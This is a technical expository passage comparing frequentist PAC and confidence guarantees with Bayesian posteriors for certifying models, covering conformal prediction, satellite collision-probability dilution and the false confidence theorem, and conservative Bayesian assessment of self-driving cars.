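A certifying body that knows the mix of models it tests can calculate what share of its certificates are false. The share was 47% when 900 of 1,000 models had a true error just above 1%. An engineer with one certified model usually doesn't know this mix. A Bayesian engineer instead starts with a prior over the model's possible true errors and updates it with Bayes' rule.

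A model with true error $p$ passes the 459-case test with probability $(1-p)^{459}$. If $\pi(p)$ is the prior density, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr\big[\,p>0.01 \,\big|\, \text{pass}\,\big] \;=\; \frac{\int_{0.01}^{1}(1-p)^{459}\,\pi(p)\,dp}{\int_{0}^{1}(1-p)^{459}\,\pi(p)\,dp}.$$

The numerator is the prior probability that the model has a true error above 1% and still passes, and the denominator is the prior probability that it passes. Suppose the engineer starts with a uniform prior, which treats all error rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The fraction is then $0.99^{460}$, or 0.98%, so the posterior probability that the true error is below 1% is 99.02%. The test's confidence level is 99%, or 99.01% by exact calculation.

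The two numbers nearly match, although only the posterior depends on a prior.

### Where the match comes from

The match also extends to tests with failures. After $k$ failures in $n$ cases, the exact binomial upper limit is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\delta$. To see how this relates to a posterior, imagine drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 for each case, and counting the case as a failure if its number is below $p$. There are at most $k$ failures exactly when the $(k+1)$th smallest number is $p$ or higher. That number follows a beta distribution, so

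$$\Pr\big[\,\text{at most } k \text{ failures} \,\big|\, p\,\big] \;=\; \Pr\big[\,\mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\,n-k) \ge p\,\big].$$

The upper limit at confidence $1-\delta$ is therefore the value that a $\mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\,n-k)$ variable exceeds with probability $\delta$.

If a Bayesian's prior density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, the posterior after the same test is $\mathrm{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k)$. This equals the distribution above if $a=1$ and $b=0$, which makes the prior density proportional to $1/(1-p)$. That prior is called improper because the total area under its curve is infinite, as the curve rises too steeply near an error rate of 100%. It can't represent anyone's actual beliefs, but the posterior is an ordinary probability distribution once the model has handled at least one case correctly.

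The uniform prior has $a=b=1$, so the confidence level equals the posterior probability it would give if one clean case were removed from the data. With hundreds of cases, this difference hardly matters. After one failure in 459 cases, the exact method supports a 1% ceiling on the failure rate at 94.4% confidence, and the uniform prior gives a 94.5% posterior probability that the rate is below 1%.

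For this test, the confidence level and the posterior agree if the prior is roughly flat over the error rates that could plausibly produce a pass, from zero to about 2%. An engineer who is sure that the true error is below 5%, and treats all values up to 5% as equally likely, also ends up with a posterior of 99.02%. Models with an error rate near 5% practically never pass all 459 cases, so the prior probability given to such error rates makes practically no difference.

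### The same pass under other priors

Suppose the engineer knows that the model has one of two error rates and gives each a probability of one half. If the rates are 0.1% and 2%, a pass is about 6,700 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, so the posterior probability of the higher rate is about 0.015%. If the rates are 0.9% and 1.1%, a pass is only 2.5 times as likely at the lower rate, and the posterior probability of the higher rate is about 28%.

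| Prior belief about the true error | Posterior probability that it is above 1% after a pass |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0% to 100% | 0.98% |
| 0.1% or 2%, even odds | 0.015% |
| 0.9% or 1.1%, even odds | 28% |
| Just above 1% (90% likely) or 0.5% (10% likely) | 47% |

Every row uses the same data, epsilon and delta. The last row shows the certifying body's false share, interpreted as a degree of belief about one model.

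A developer who improves a model only until it seems to meet a 1% requirement could give rise to something like the third prior. A run of 459 clean cases would then be unlikely under either error rate, so it would do little to show which one is correct.

### What delta guarantees to a Bayesian

Delta does limit the posterior on average. Let $\theta$ stand for everything the guarantee treats as fixed but unknown, such as the data distribution and the correct labelling. The guarantee limits the probability of a false bound to $\delta$ for every $\theta$. Suppose a Bayesian chooses a prior $\Pi$ over $\theta$ before the sample arrives, and let $q(S)$ be the posterior probability that the bound is false given sample $S$. Then

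$$\mathbb{E}\big[q(S)\big] \;=\; \Pr\big[\text{bound false}\big] \;=\; \int \Pr_S\big[\text{bound false} \,\big|\, \theta\big]\,d\Pi(\theta) \;\le\; \delta .$$

The left side and the integral both give the probability of a false bound, the first by summing over samples and the second by integrating over $\theta$. The integral is an average of numbers that are all at most $\delta$, so it can't exceed $\delta$. If a test issues no certificate, $q(S)$ is zero.

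By Markov's inequality, the posterior probability $q(S)$ that the bound is false exceeds $k\delta$ on at most $1/k$ of samples, since otherwise those samples alone would push the average above $\delta$. For example, it exceeds $10\delta$ on at most a tenth of samples.

For the threshold learner with 100 uniform points, delta is 4.8%. A Bayesian who treats all thresholds as equally likely puts the probability that the bound is false at more than ten times delta only if the visible gap is wider than about 0.057, which happens in about 2% of samples. Markov's inequality gives an upper limit of 10% of samples, which can't be improved in general. The program that ignores its data and announces "true error below 0%" on a random 5% of runs has a posterior failure probability of 100% on those runs. That is 20 times its delta, and Markov's limit for a factor of 20 is also 5% of runs.

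In the 459-case test, an engineer who thought the true error was either 0.9% or 1.1% expected the model to pass only about 1.1% of the time. The 28% posterior applies only after such a pass. Averaged over all test results, the posterior probability of a false certificate is about 0.3%. Like the false share of certificates, the posterior probability after a pass can't exceed $\delta$ divided by the probability of passing, which here is calculated from the prior. So for anyone who gave the model at least an even chance of passing, the probability of a false certificate after a pass is at most 2%, regardless of the prior's other details.

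These results average over samples using the probabilities that the Bayesian's own prior assigns to them. If the prior is badly wrong, most of the samples that actually arrive may be ones the Bayesian expected to be rare. The results also require the Bayesian to choose the prior before seeing the data. After a pass, someone could always pick a prior that puts all its weight on a true error of 2%, which would make the posterior probability of a false certificate 100%. The results hold on average for any prior chosen in advance, but not for all priors at once on the sample in hand.

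### Fixing the target or fixing the data

PAC theory fixes the target, the correct labelling the learner is trying to find, and bounds how often a random sample misleads the learner. The owner of a trained model knows the sample but not the target. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) criticized PAC and VC theory for fixing the target rather than the sample. He showed that low error on a large training set and a small VC dimension don't justify concluding that error on unseen cases is probably low.

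For example, suppose a fixed spam filter is tested on messages drawn from a billion equally likely ones, and an engineer's prior treats the correct label of each message as a separate coin toss. The filter then labels 459 different messages correctly with probability $2^{-459}$, or about one in $10^{138}$. Even if it does, the labels of the other messages are still coin tosses, so its true error is almost certainly close to 50%. Practically every certificate the tester issues is therefore false, but delta is still valid because the tester almost never issues one.

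This prior also leads to Wolpert's best-known conclusion, that all learning algorithms have the same error on unseen cases when averaged over all targets. Choosing the algorithm with the lowest error on held-out data, as cross-validation does, therefore works no better on average than choosing the one with the highest error.

The prior is extreme because it rules out learning. However many messages the engineer sees, the next one is still equally likely to be spam or not. Few people who have used a spam filter believe this, and an engineer who saw a real filter pass 459 cases would have good reason to abandon the prior. Wolpert's logical point doesn't depend on this prior. Getting from "bad samples are rare for every target" to "the target is probably one for which this sample is good" requires some distribution over targets, and a PAC guarantee doesn't provide one.

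Wolpert also measured error only on cases outside the training set. If 90% of new messages repeat ones from the training set and the filter gets all of those right, a true error of 1% means an error of 10% on the rest. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues showed how to use the data to bound the difference between these two error rates. Their bound addresses the choice of error measure, but it doesn't give the probability of a target given the sample.

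A learning theory can also include the prior from the beginning, as in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994). In the paper's model, the target is drawn at random from a prior, and the learner then sees correctly labeled examples one at a time. The targets that fit all the labels so far make up the "version space". The posterior is the prior restricted to the version space and rescaled to sum to one.

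For the threshold learner, the version space is the gap between the largest positive point and the smallest negative one. A uniform prior over thresholds gives a uniform posterior over the gap. This is why the Bayesian probabilities for that learner matched the frequencies among samples with the same gap.

A learner can also use the posterior to predict more accurately. Haussler and colleagues study the Bayes algorithm, which gives each new case the label that the posterior favors, and the Gibbs algorithm, which predicts with a target drawn at random from the posterior. If the inputs are uniform and the gap is 0.02 wide, the expected true error is 1% for the learner that uses the largest positive point as its threshold, 0.67% for the Gibbs algorithm, and 0.5% for the Bayes algorithm, which in effect puts its threshold in the middle of the gap.

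The paper responds to practitioners' complaints that VC bounds are too pessimistic. It attributes the pessimism to the bounds' allowing for the worst target, the worst distribution of inputs, and any learner that fits the sample, even one that always picks the worst such model. Haussler and colleagues replace the worst target with an average over the prior and analyze particular algorithms. For most of their results, they also take the sequence of inputs as given, because a real learner already has its data. They then remove the averages one at a time and recover some of the main VC results, so the same framework can give both average-case and worst-case bounds.

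However, the prior might be wrong. If the targets come from a different distribution, the bound on the number of mistakes grows by a term that measures the distance between that distribution and the prior. A learner who doesn't know the real distribution can't calculate this term.

*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) continues this approach with modern systems in mind. It compares a task in which the correct label depends on one input feature with a task in which it depends on all of them. The first should be easier to learn, but a VC bound is the same for both if the learner uses the same class of models. A Bayesian analysis can distinguish them because it makes assumptions about how the labels arise. One chapter covers learners whose prior doesn't match the process that generates the data.

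### Posteriors without a prior

Fisher tried to get a posterior without choosing a prior. His fiducial argument, from 1930, starts with a quantity whose distribution is the same whatever the true value is. For example, if an instrument adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the reading minus the true value has a standard normal distribution. If the reading is 3.2, Fisher would still give the difference that distribution and conclude that the true value has a normal distribution centered on 3.2.

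A Bayesian with a flat prior over all numbers gets the same answer, and Fisher's step is harmless in that case. The step fails when the reading gives information about the noise. For example, Peter's quantity can't be negative. If he gets a reading of −2, the fiducial argument assigns a 97.7% probability to negative values, which are impossible.

With pass-or-fail data, the argument gives two different answers. The exact upper limits at all confidence levels define the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\,n-k)$, but the exact lower limits define $\mathrm{Beta}(k,\,n-k+1)$, which corresponds to a prior proportional to $1/p$. After one failure in 459 cases, the upper limits imply a 5.6% probability that the true error is above 1%, and the lower limits imply 1.0%.

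*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) places conformal prediction in this tradition through a rule that the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1968. Before anyone collects data, the next value is equally likely to fall into any of the $n+1$ intervals that $n$ earlier values will create, as long as ties are impossible. Hill's rule keeps these probabilities equal after the values are known. Someone who looks at a particular 90% conformal set and gives it a 90% chance of containing the correct label is reasoning the same way.

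No ordinary prior leads to these probabilities for every possible sample. We can prove this with just two values, $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose joint distribution stays the same if we swap them. Suppose that, whatever the first value turns out to be, the second has an even chance of being larger. Then for any cutoff $c$,

$$\Pr[X_2>X_1>c] = \tfrac12\Pr[X_1>c], \qquad \Pr[X_1>X_2>c] = \tfrac12\Pr[X_1>c],$$

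where the second equation follows by swapping the values. Adding the two shows that both values are above $c$ as often as the first one is. Whenever the first value is above $c$, the second must therefore be above it too. That can hold for every cutoff only if the two values are always equal, which contradicts the even chance. A Bayesian with a real prior avoids the problem, because after an unusually high first value, the next one is more likely to be lower.

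Datta and colleagues prove the corresponding result for longer sequences. They also show that someone who kept using such probabilities as more data arrived would be open to an infinite set of bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. They don't dispute conformal prediction's coverage guarantee. They recommend using conformal prediction as a final check on a system's output, and using a full probability model if later stages need to update or reuse the uncertainty.

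Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model*, use the rule to produce what they call prior-free posteriors. To estimate a population's average from a sample of values between 0 and 1, the method picks one of the $n+1$ intervals at random, draws a new value uniformly from it, adds that value to the data, and repeats until the average settles. The distribution of final averages over many runs serves as the posterior. Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge that their predictive distribution isn't a conditional probability from a joint model of past and future data. The method also replaces the choice of a prior with another choice, the rule for placing each new value inside its interval.

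### A bound for every prior?

Snell and Griffiths (2025) go further in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* and want a guarantee about the calibration data actually observed. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes's example of an astronaut leaving for Mars, who takes little comfort in a confidence statement about an imaginary population of similar vehicles and wants the probability that "*this* vehicle will operate without breakdown".

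Their method starts with $n$ calibration losses, none of which can exceed a known maximum $B$. Sorting the losses divides the loss distribution into $n+1$ parts. Nobody knows how much probability each part contains, but over repeated samples from a continuous distribution, the amounts vary like the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at $n$ random places. This is the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. Giving each part the largest loss it could contain leads to

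$$L^+ = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} U_i\,\ell_{(i)}, \qquad (U_1,\dots,U_{n+1}) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1), \qquad \ell_{(n+1)}=B ,$$

where $\ell_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest loss. If $L$ is the true average loss, their theorem states that

$$\inf_{\pi}\,\Pr\big[\,L \le b \,\big|\, \ell_1,\dots,\ell_n\,\big] \;\ge\; \Pr\big[\,L^+ \le b\,\big],$$

where the left side is the lowest posterior probability that any prior $\pi$ could give. If this were true, a user could get a posterior guarantee from these data without choosing a prior.

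The 459-case test contradicts the theorem. If a clean case has a loss of 0 and a failure has a loss of 1, $L$ is the true error. After 459 clean cases, $L^+$ is the last weight, which has a $\mathrm{Beta}(1, 459)$ distribution and is below 1% with probability 99.01%. According to the theorem, every prior should then give a posterior probability of at least 99.01% that the true error is at most 1%. But an engineer who started with even odds on a true error of either 0.9% or 1.1% has a posterior probability of only 72% that it is at most 1%.

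The claim fails even though Snell and Griffiths restrict the priors to ones flexible enough to fit the observed losses wherever they fall in the loss distribution. The engineer could satisfy this restriction by spreading 2% of the prior evenly over all error rates from 0% to 100%, and the posterior would still be about 72%. Their proof also assumes that no two losses are equal, but replacing the 0s and 1s with values scattered within a millionth of them would meet that assumption and change almost nothing.

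The proof goes wrong when it conditions on the data. It should use the distribution of the weights given the observed losses, but it uses the Dirichlet distribution, which describes the weights over repeated samples. In this example, the last weight stands for the share of new cases with a loss above the largest one observed. After a pass, that share is the true error, so the engineer knows it is either 0.9% or 1.1%. But the Dirichlet distribution gives a 98.4% probability that the share is below 0.9%.

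Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, observe that Snell and Griffiths's posterior probabilities match confidence levels only because the Dirichlet distribution is exact over repeated samples. The match fails, they note, if some kinds of input are more common in use than in calibration. Yet they repeat the claim about every prior for their own version of the bound, and add that the argument requires only that the weights are non-negative and add up to one. This can't be right, because it would allow all the weight to go on the smallest observed loss. After 459 clean cases, the true error would then have to be zero with certainty under every prior.

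Lou and Luo also derive their weights from a particular prior that assumes almost nothing about the loss distribution. On its own, this prior allows only losses that have already occurred, so 459 clean cases would again imply with certainty that the true error is zero. They avoid this by adding a weight for an unseen case with the worst possible loss. This restores the 99.01% figure for the 459-case test, but the remaining doubt comes from the added case, not from the data or the prior.

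Snell and Griffiths's bound is still useful as a confidence bound. With pass-or-fail losses and $k$ failures, $L^+$ follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\,n-k)$ distribution, so for a fixed model the method gives the exact binomial upper limit. This limit is a valid PAC-style bound over repeated calibration samples, so by the averaging argument, its posterior failure probability is on average at most delta under any prior chosen in advance.

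Their experiments test this repeated-sampling property by comparing their method with conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits the average loss over calibration sets and new cases together. They randomly split a set of labeled images into calibration and test data 10,000 times and counted how often each method exceeded its target loss. Conformal risk control exceeded its target in 43.8% of splits, which its guarantee allows. Their method, with a permitted failure rate of 5%, exceeded its target in 5.1%, and its prediction sets were only slightly larger on average (3.04 labels instead of 2.93). These are frequencies over redrawn calibration sets, so they support the 95% as a confidence level and would be the same whatever prior a user held.

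## Does a Bayesian posterior give a safer answer?

Someone who has to approve a model wants to know the probability that this particular model is safe, which a posterior gives and a confidence level does not. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the fact that an assessor can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. It therefore makes sense to state how much doubt remains.

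Decision-makers can also use a posterior probability directly to weigh costs. For example, if a collision would cost a satellite operator 10,000 times as much as a maneuver that avoids it, the operator should maneuver whenever the probability of a collision is above 1 in 10,000. A posterior can also include evidence other than test data, such as a mathematical proof that a backup system works.

All of this assumes that the posterior probability is reliable. The most serious objection comes from satellite tracking, where a standard posterior can assign a very high probability that two satellites will miss each other when they are about to collide.

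### When poor data make a collision look unlikely

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines how operators calculate the probability that two orbiting objects will collide. The calculation uses the plane perpendicular to the objects' relative motion. They collide if the distance between them in this plane is less than $R$, their combined radius.

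1. Tracking data give an estimate of the objects' relative position at their closest approach. The estimated distance between them is $D$, and the error in each direction is normal with standard deviation $S$.
2. With a flat prior, the posterior for the true relative position is a bell-shaped hill centered on the estimate, also with standard deviation $S$.
3. The collision probability is the share of this hill that lies within a distance $R$ of zero.

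If $S$ is at least a few times $R$, this share is roughly

$$\frac{R^2}{2S^2}\; e^{-D^2/2S^2}.$$

Suppose the estimated distance is $5R$. With an error of $1.6R$, the collision probability is 0.21%. As the error grows, the probability first rises, reaching 1.47% at $3.5R$, because more of the distribution reaches the collision circle. It then falls to 0.12% at $20R$ and 0.002% at $160R$, because the distribution covers such a large area that little of it lies inside the circle. Engineers call this fall "probability dilution".

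The calculated collision probability can be low even when the data point to a direct hit. With $D=0$, it is $1-e^{-R^2/2S^2}$, which is 0.5% at $S=10R$. An operator with data of this quality will always calculate at least a 99.5% probability of a miss, even if the satellites are on a collision course. Balch and colleagues note that errors above $10R$ are normal, since satellites are meters across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of meters.

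Operators can respond by treating even small collision probabilities as high risk. One NASA group sets the threshold at 0.044%. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold catches 91.2% of head-on collisions at $S=10R$, 64.8% at $20R$, and none above about $34R$. These figures follow from the formula because the estimated distance in a head-on collision is all noise, which makes $e^{-D^2/2S^2}$ equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The share of collisions missed is therefore the threshold divided by the highest probability possible at that $S$. At $20R$ that is 0.044% divided by 0.125%, or 35%. For two objects with a combined radius of five meters, no collision can set off the alarm until the tracking error falls below about 170 meters.

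Repeating the calculation with worse data doesn't change either satellite's path. Dilution would make sense if the randomness were in the satellites' motion. For example, if two satellites are on a collision course and a faulty thruster gives one a large random push, they will probably miss.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that some version of this problem affects most posteriors for continuous quantities. Let $\theta$ be the true value, $X$ the random data, and $q_X(A)$ the posterior probability that $\theta$ lies in a set $A$. The theorem assumes that the posterior has a density with a finite peak for practically all data. Then for every $\theta$, every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta$ and for which

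$$\Pr_{X}\big[\,q_X(A) \ge 1-\alpha \,\big|\, \theta\,\big] \;\ge\; \beta .$$

For example, with $\alpha$ = 1% and $\beta$ = 95%, some false claim gets a posterior probability of at least 99% in at least 95% of samples.

The proof uses a tiny region around the true value. The posterior's peak is finite, so a small enough region nearly always gets very little probability, and the false claim that $\theta$ lies outside it gets the rest. For example, with one measurement, normal noise of standard deviation 1 and a flat prior, the posterior density never exceeds 0.4, so an interval of width 0.025 around the true value gets at most 1% of the probability. Whatever the measurement is, the posterior assigns at least 99% to the false claim that $\theta$ lies outside that interval.

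In the theorem, the set $A$ is chosen after $\theta$, so it can depend on the true value. You couldn't identify the claim that $\theta$ lies in $A$ without knowing $\theta$, and the theorem doesn't show that any claim chosen in advance is affected. In the satellite case, however, the problem fixes the claim, which is that the satellites will miss each other.

Balch and colleagues trace the trouble to the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 100%. Poor data give little support to "collision", so "no collision" must get a high probability. They propose a different standard, under which a false claim may receive a belief of $1-\alpha$ or more in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of samples. Confidence regions meet this standard if a claim gets a belief of $1-\alpha$ when it is true throughout the region and zero otherwise. The 459-case test works this way too, since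 a failed test supports neither "true error at most 1%" nor its opposite.

For satellites, they recommend drawing a region that extends four standard deviations in every direction from each estimated position, and maneuvering whenever the two regions overlap. If the errors are normally distributed and their size is known, an operator who does this will miss a real collision at most 0.227% of the time, however noisy the data.

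### Which claims are affected?

A common reply is that the theorem proves only that some affected claim exists, and the one in the proof is a claim nobody would make. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that the theorem is in a sense "obvious", and that this is partly why most statisticians haven't taken it very seriously. He then identifies a wider group of affected claims. When someone measures several quantities with normal noise and uses a flat prior, the affected claims include those that place the true values outside a convex region (one without dents or holes). "No collision" is such a claim, because the collision circle is convex.

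Martin proves that if the true values lie exactly on the region's edge, the claim gets a posterior probability of 95% or more in over 5% of samples, and the corresponding result holds at every other level. In one of his examples, with two quantities and a true distance from zero of 1, the false claim that the distance is greater than 1 gets a posterior probability above 60% for every possible data set. The noise in effect enters the posterior twice. It raises the squared distance of the estimate from zero by $2S^2$ on average, and the spread of the posterior around that estimate adds another $2S^2$.

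A claim about a single error rate can avoid the problem. In the 459-case test, an engineer with a uniform prior reaches 99% confidence only if every case passes, so false confidence at this level occurs with probability at most delta.

The problem can return when an overall rate combines many unknown ones. Suppose a tester sorts prompts into 100 equally common categories, sees no failures in ten cases from each, and gives each category's failure rate a separate uniform prior. The posterior mean for each category is 1 in 12, and the posterior for the overall rate is concentrated near that value. The tester is therefore more than 99.99% sure that the model fails more than 5% of the time, even if the model never fails. Overestimating the failure rate is a cautious error, but priors that favor low failure rates in every category could lead the tester to underestimate it.

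### A better prior, or a rule that weighs costs

*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) attributes false confidence to using the wrong prior. If the prior matches how often each true value occurs, posterior probabilities are correct over the whole population of cases. For example, about one in 1,000 satellite encounters with a calculated collision probability of 0.1% will end in a collision. Balch and colleagues accept this but doubt that anyone will soon have such a prior for satellite positions.

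A correct prior makes the probabilities right on average over encounters, but it doesn't limit the share of collisions that the operator overlooks. Suppose relative positions are spread evenly over a wide area, so that the flat prior is correct, and the error is $20R$. Every pair that collides will still have been given at least a 99.87% probability of missing. That figure is accurate, because nearly all the pairs that receive it do miss, but the operator gets no warning of the collisions.

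A defender of posteriors can add that an operator need not treat a 99.87% probability of no collision as "safe". An operator who maneuvers when the collision probability reaches 1 in 10,000 would act on many of these encounters, and would miss 8% of head-on collisions at $20R$ instead of 35%. Above about $71R$, though, no data can bring the probability up to this threshold either. That is reasonable for an operator who weighs the burden of maneuvers against the harm of collisions. At $100R$, even the most alarming data give a collision probability of 0.005%, so if the prior is right, the operator would make at least 20,000 maneuvers for every collision avoided. An operator who has promised to catch a fixed share of collisions can't use this argument. Either operator may do better to wait for more tracking data.

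NASA's analysts have taken a position close to the cost argument. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) compares a diluted probability to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large parking lot. The cars are probably not side by side, but there is no evidence that they are far apart. The paper's table of outcomes therefore labels a low probability from noisy data "No Conclusion" instead of "Safe".

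They nevertheless recommend not maneuvering in such cases. Maneuvers carry risks, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupt a satellite's work. Operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which accounts for about 95% of potential collisions. Hejduk and colleagues tested the alternatives on past encounters of twelve NASA satellites, using the data available two days before closest approach. Among the encounters with diluted probabilities, using the ordinary probability would have led to 48 maneuvers. Replacing each probability with the highest value it could take if the error were smaller would have led to 95. Requiring a 95% confidence region to stay clear of the collision circle would have led to 364.

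Balch and colleagues object that this policy tolerates "blind risk", because the collision probability can't distinguish ambiguous cases from those confirmed safe. The counts show how much of a burden more caution would impose, but not how many collisions it would prevent. NASA's policy is a reasonable way to limit that burden as long as nobody reports "No Conclusion" as "safe".

### Confidence distributions

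Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, offer a way to avoid dilution while still spreading 100% over the possible distances. A confidence distribution looks like a posterior, but it comes from the confidence limits at all levels and needs no prior. After an estimated distance $d$, the confidence that the true distance is at most $r$ is

$$C(r) \;=\; \Pr\big[\,\text{estimated distance} \ge d \,\big|\, \text{true distance} = r\,\big].$$

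Cunen and colleagues simulated two satellites that barely collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2.00. At every noise level, the confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only 5% of data sets. The Bayesian posterior assigned more than 95% probability to a miss increasingly often as the noise grew. In one data set with an estimated distance of 5.00, the 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 8.63, which includes distances at which the satellites collide. The Bayesian interval ran from 2.01 to 9.57, which excludes all of those distances.

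Applying their formula to the earlier example, with an estimated distance of $5R$, shows how far apart the two methods can be.

| Tracking error $S$ | Posterior probability of collision | Confidence in collision |
|---|---|---|
| $1.6R$ | 0.21% | 1.6% |
| $3.5R$ | 1.47% | 38% |
| $20R$ | 0.12% | 97% |
| $160R$ | 0.002% | 99.95% |

The 97% means that if the true distance were $R$, data this noisy would give an estimate of $5R$ or more 97% of the time, so the estimate is no reason to rule out a collision. It does not mean that a collision is 97% likely. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution*, show that the distribution places a lump of confidence on a distance of exactly zero. They defend the lump as the feature that prevents dilution, and interpret the resulting confidence as a p-value. At $160R$,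 nearly all the confidence is in this lump. It would be absurd to read that as a degree of belief, because poor radar data are no reason to expect a distance of exactly zero.

These methods therefore let an operator limit the share of collisions overlooked, but they don't give the probability of a collision, and they don't refute the theorem. Cunen and colleagues claim only that statements about intervals are free of false confidence, and Lee and Lee argue that an operator can prevent dilution without removing false confidence from every claim. In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) still prefer to give up the rule that belief in a claim and belief in its opposite must add up to 100%, but they concede that in most applications Bayesian methods give reasonable answers to at least some questions.

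Controlling error this way can produce many alarms. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues compared collision probabilities with p-values on a large set of NASA encounter records in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*. The collision probability was at least 1 in 10,000 for 315 encounters. The p-value, which is small only when the data make a collision implausible, was above the same threshold for 11,576. The records contain no actual collisions, so we can't tell from them whether any of the extra alarms were worthwhile.

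### Stating only part of a prior

The flat prior in the satellite case was chosen for convenience and didn't represent anyone's considered opinion. Safety assessors often have good evidence for one or two statements about a system's failure rate, but not for a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues developed for critical software, requires only those statements. Its result is the lowest posterior probability of safety that any prior consistent with them would give.

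*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about $h = 1.09\times10^{-8}$ deaths per mile in 2013. A company aims for a rate 100 times lower, $g = 1.09\times10^{-10}$. Before any road tests, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal, based on evidence such as the verification of simple backup systems. The assessor specifies almost nothing else about the prior, and wants to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

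The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at $g$, the highest death rate that still meets the goal. It puts the other 10% just above $h$, where an unsafe car has the best chance of getting through the test. If $\theta$ is now the assessor's prior confidence in the goal, the lowest posterior probability of safety after $n$ miles without a death is

$$\frac{\theta\,(1-g)^n}{\theta\,(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-h)^n}.$$

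The Bayesian posterior reaches 95% after 69 million miles, while a classical test at 95% confidence takes 275 million. If the assessor's prior confidence is only 10%, the Bayesian requirement rises to 476 million miles.

The reduction in road testing comes entirely from the 90% starting confidence, so that number needs good evidence. An assessor who started with 95% confidence that the goal was met would need no road tests.

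The goal also has to be well below the ceiling the assessor wants to certify. In the 459-case test, an assessor who starts with even odds that the true error is at most 0.1% can claim, after a pass, at least a 98.5% probability that it is at most 1%. But if the assessor can say only that the true error has an even chance of being at most 1%, the worst prior puts half its weight at 1% and half just above. A pass is almost equally likely at either value, so the probability stays at 50%.

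Failures can greatly increase the mileage this method requires. With 43 deaths and a claimed ceiling of $8.72\times10^{-9}$ deaths per mile, Zhao and colleagues find that the method needs about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 to 6.4 billion for the other methods they consider. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest death rate the assessor allows, $10^{-15}$ per mile. At that rate 43 deaths are practically impossible, so the prior confidence doesn't help. The $10^{-15}$ is only an illustrative figure for a nearly perfect car, and by the same formula, raising it to $10^{-12}$ would cut the requirement to about 45 billion miles.

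Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that the method's caution is "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior changes with the data and with the claim. They also show that, with a uniform prior, 4,602 successful runs of a program make it 99% probable that the next 46 will succeed. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, the same conclusion requires 46,861 successful runs. The smaller number depends on how the uniform prior distributes probability within each range, and an assessor may have no reason to believe that distribution.

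### Error frequency or degree of belief

The self-driving car tests show what each approach controls. For each test, the table gives the share of cars just above the human death rate that would pass, and the lowest posterior probability of safety after a pass for assessors who began 90% or 10% confident that the car met the goal.

| Miles without a death | Unsafe cars that pass | Lowest posterior, 90% prior | Lowest posterior, 10% prior |
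|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 47% | 95% | 19% |
| 275 million | 5% | 99.4% | 68% |
| 476 million | 0.6% | 99.9% | 95% |

The classical 275-million-mile test limits how often an unsafe car passes, without needing a prior. But after a pass, someone who doubted the car from the start could reasonably be only 68% confident that it is safe.

The 69-million-mile test guarantees a belief of at least 95% only if the assessor's 90% prior confidence was justified, and it passes nearly half of the cars that are slightly worse than human drivers. A regulator who wants both kinds of protection can require the longer of the two distances, which for an assessor with 90% prior confidence is the full 275 million miles.

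## How should delta enter a safety calculation?

A hazard analysis usually needs one number for each component, the probability that it fails when the system relies on it. A PAC-style guarantee gives two numbers, epsilon and delta. If epsilon is one in a million and delta is 1%, an engineer who passes on only epsilon understates the failure probability the guarantee allows by a factor of about 10,000.

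### One number from two

Suppose a learner draws a training sample, returns a model, and uses it on one new case. Let $b$ be the probability of a bad training sample, which is at most $\delta$. After a good sample, the model errs on the new case with probability at most $\varepsilon$. After a bad one, the guarantee gives no limit, so the model might always err. Averaged over training samples,

$$\Pr_{S,\,x}\big[\,h_S \text{ errs on } x\,\big] \;\le\; (1-b)\,\varepsilon + b \;\le\; \varepsilon(1-\delta)+\delta .$$

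The last step holds because the middle expression increases with $b$. If epsilon is one in a million and delta is 1%, the upper bound is 1.0001%, nearly all of it from delta. As in the one-layer conformal guarantee, this probability is taken over both the sample and the new case.

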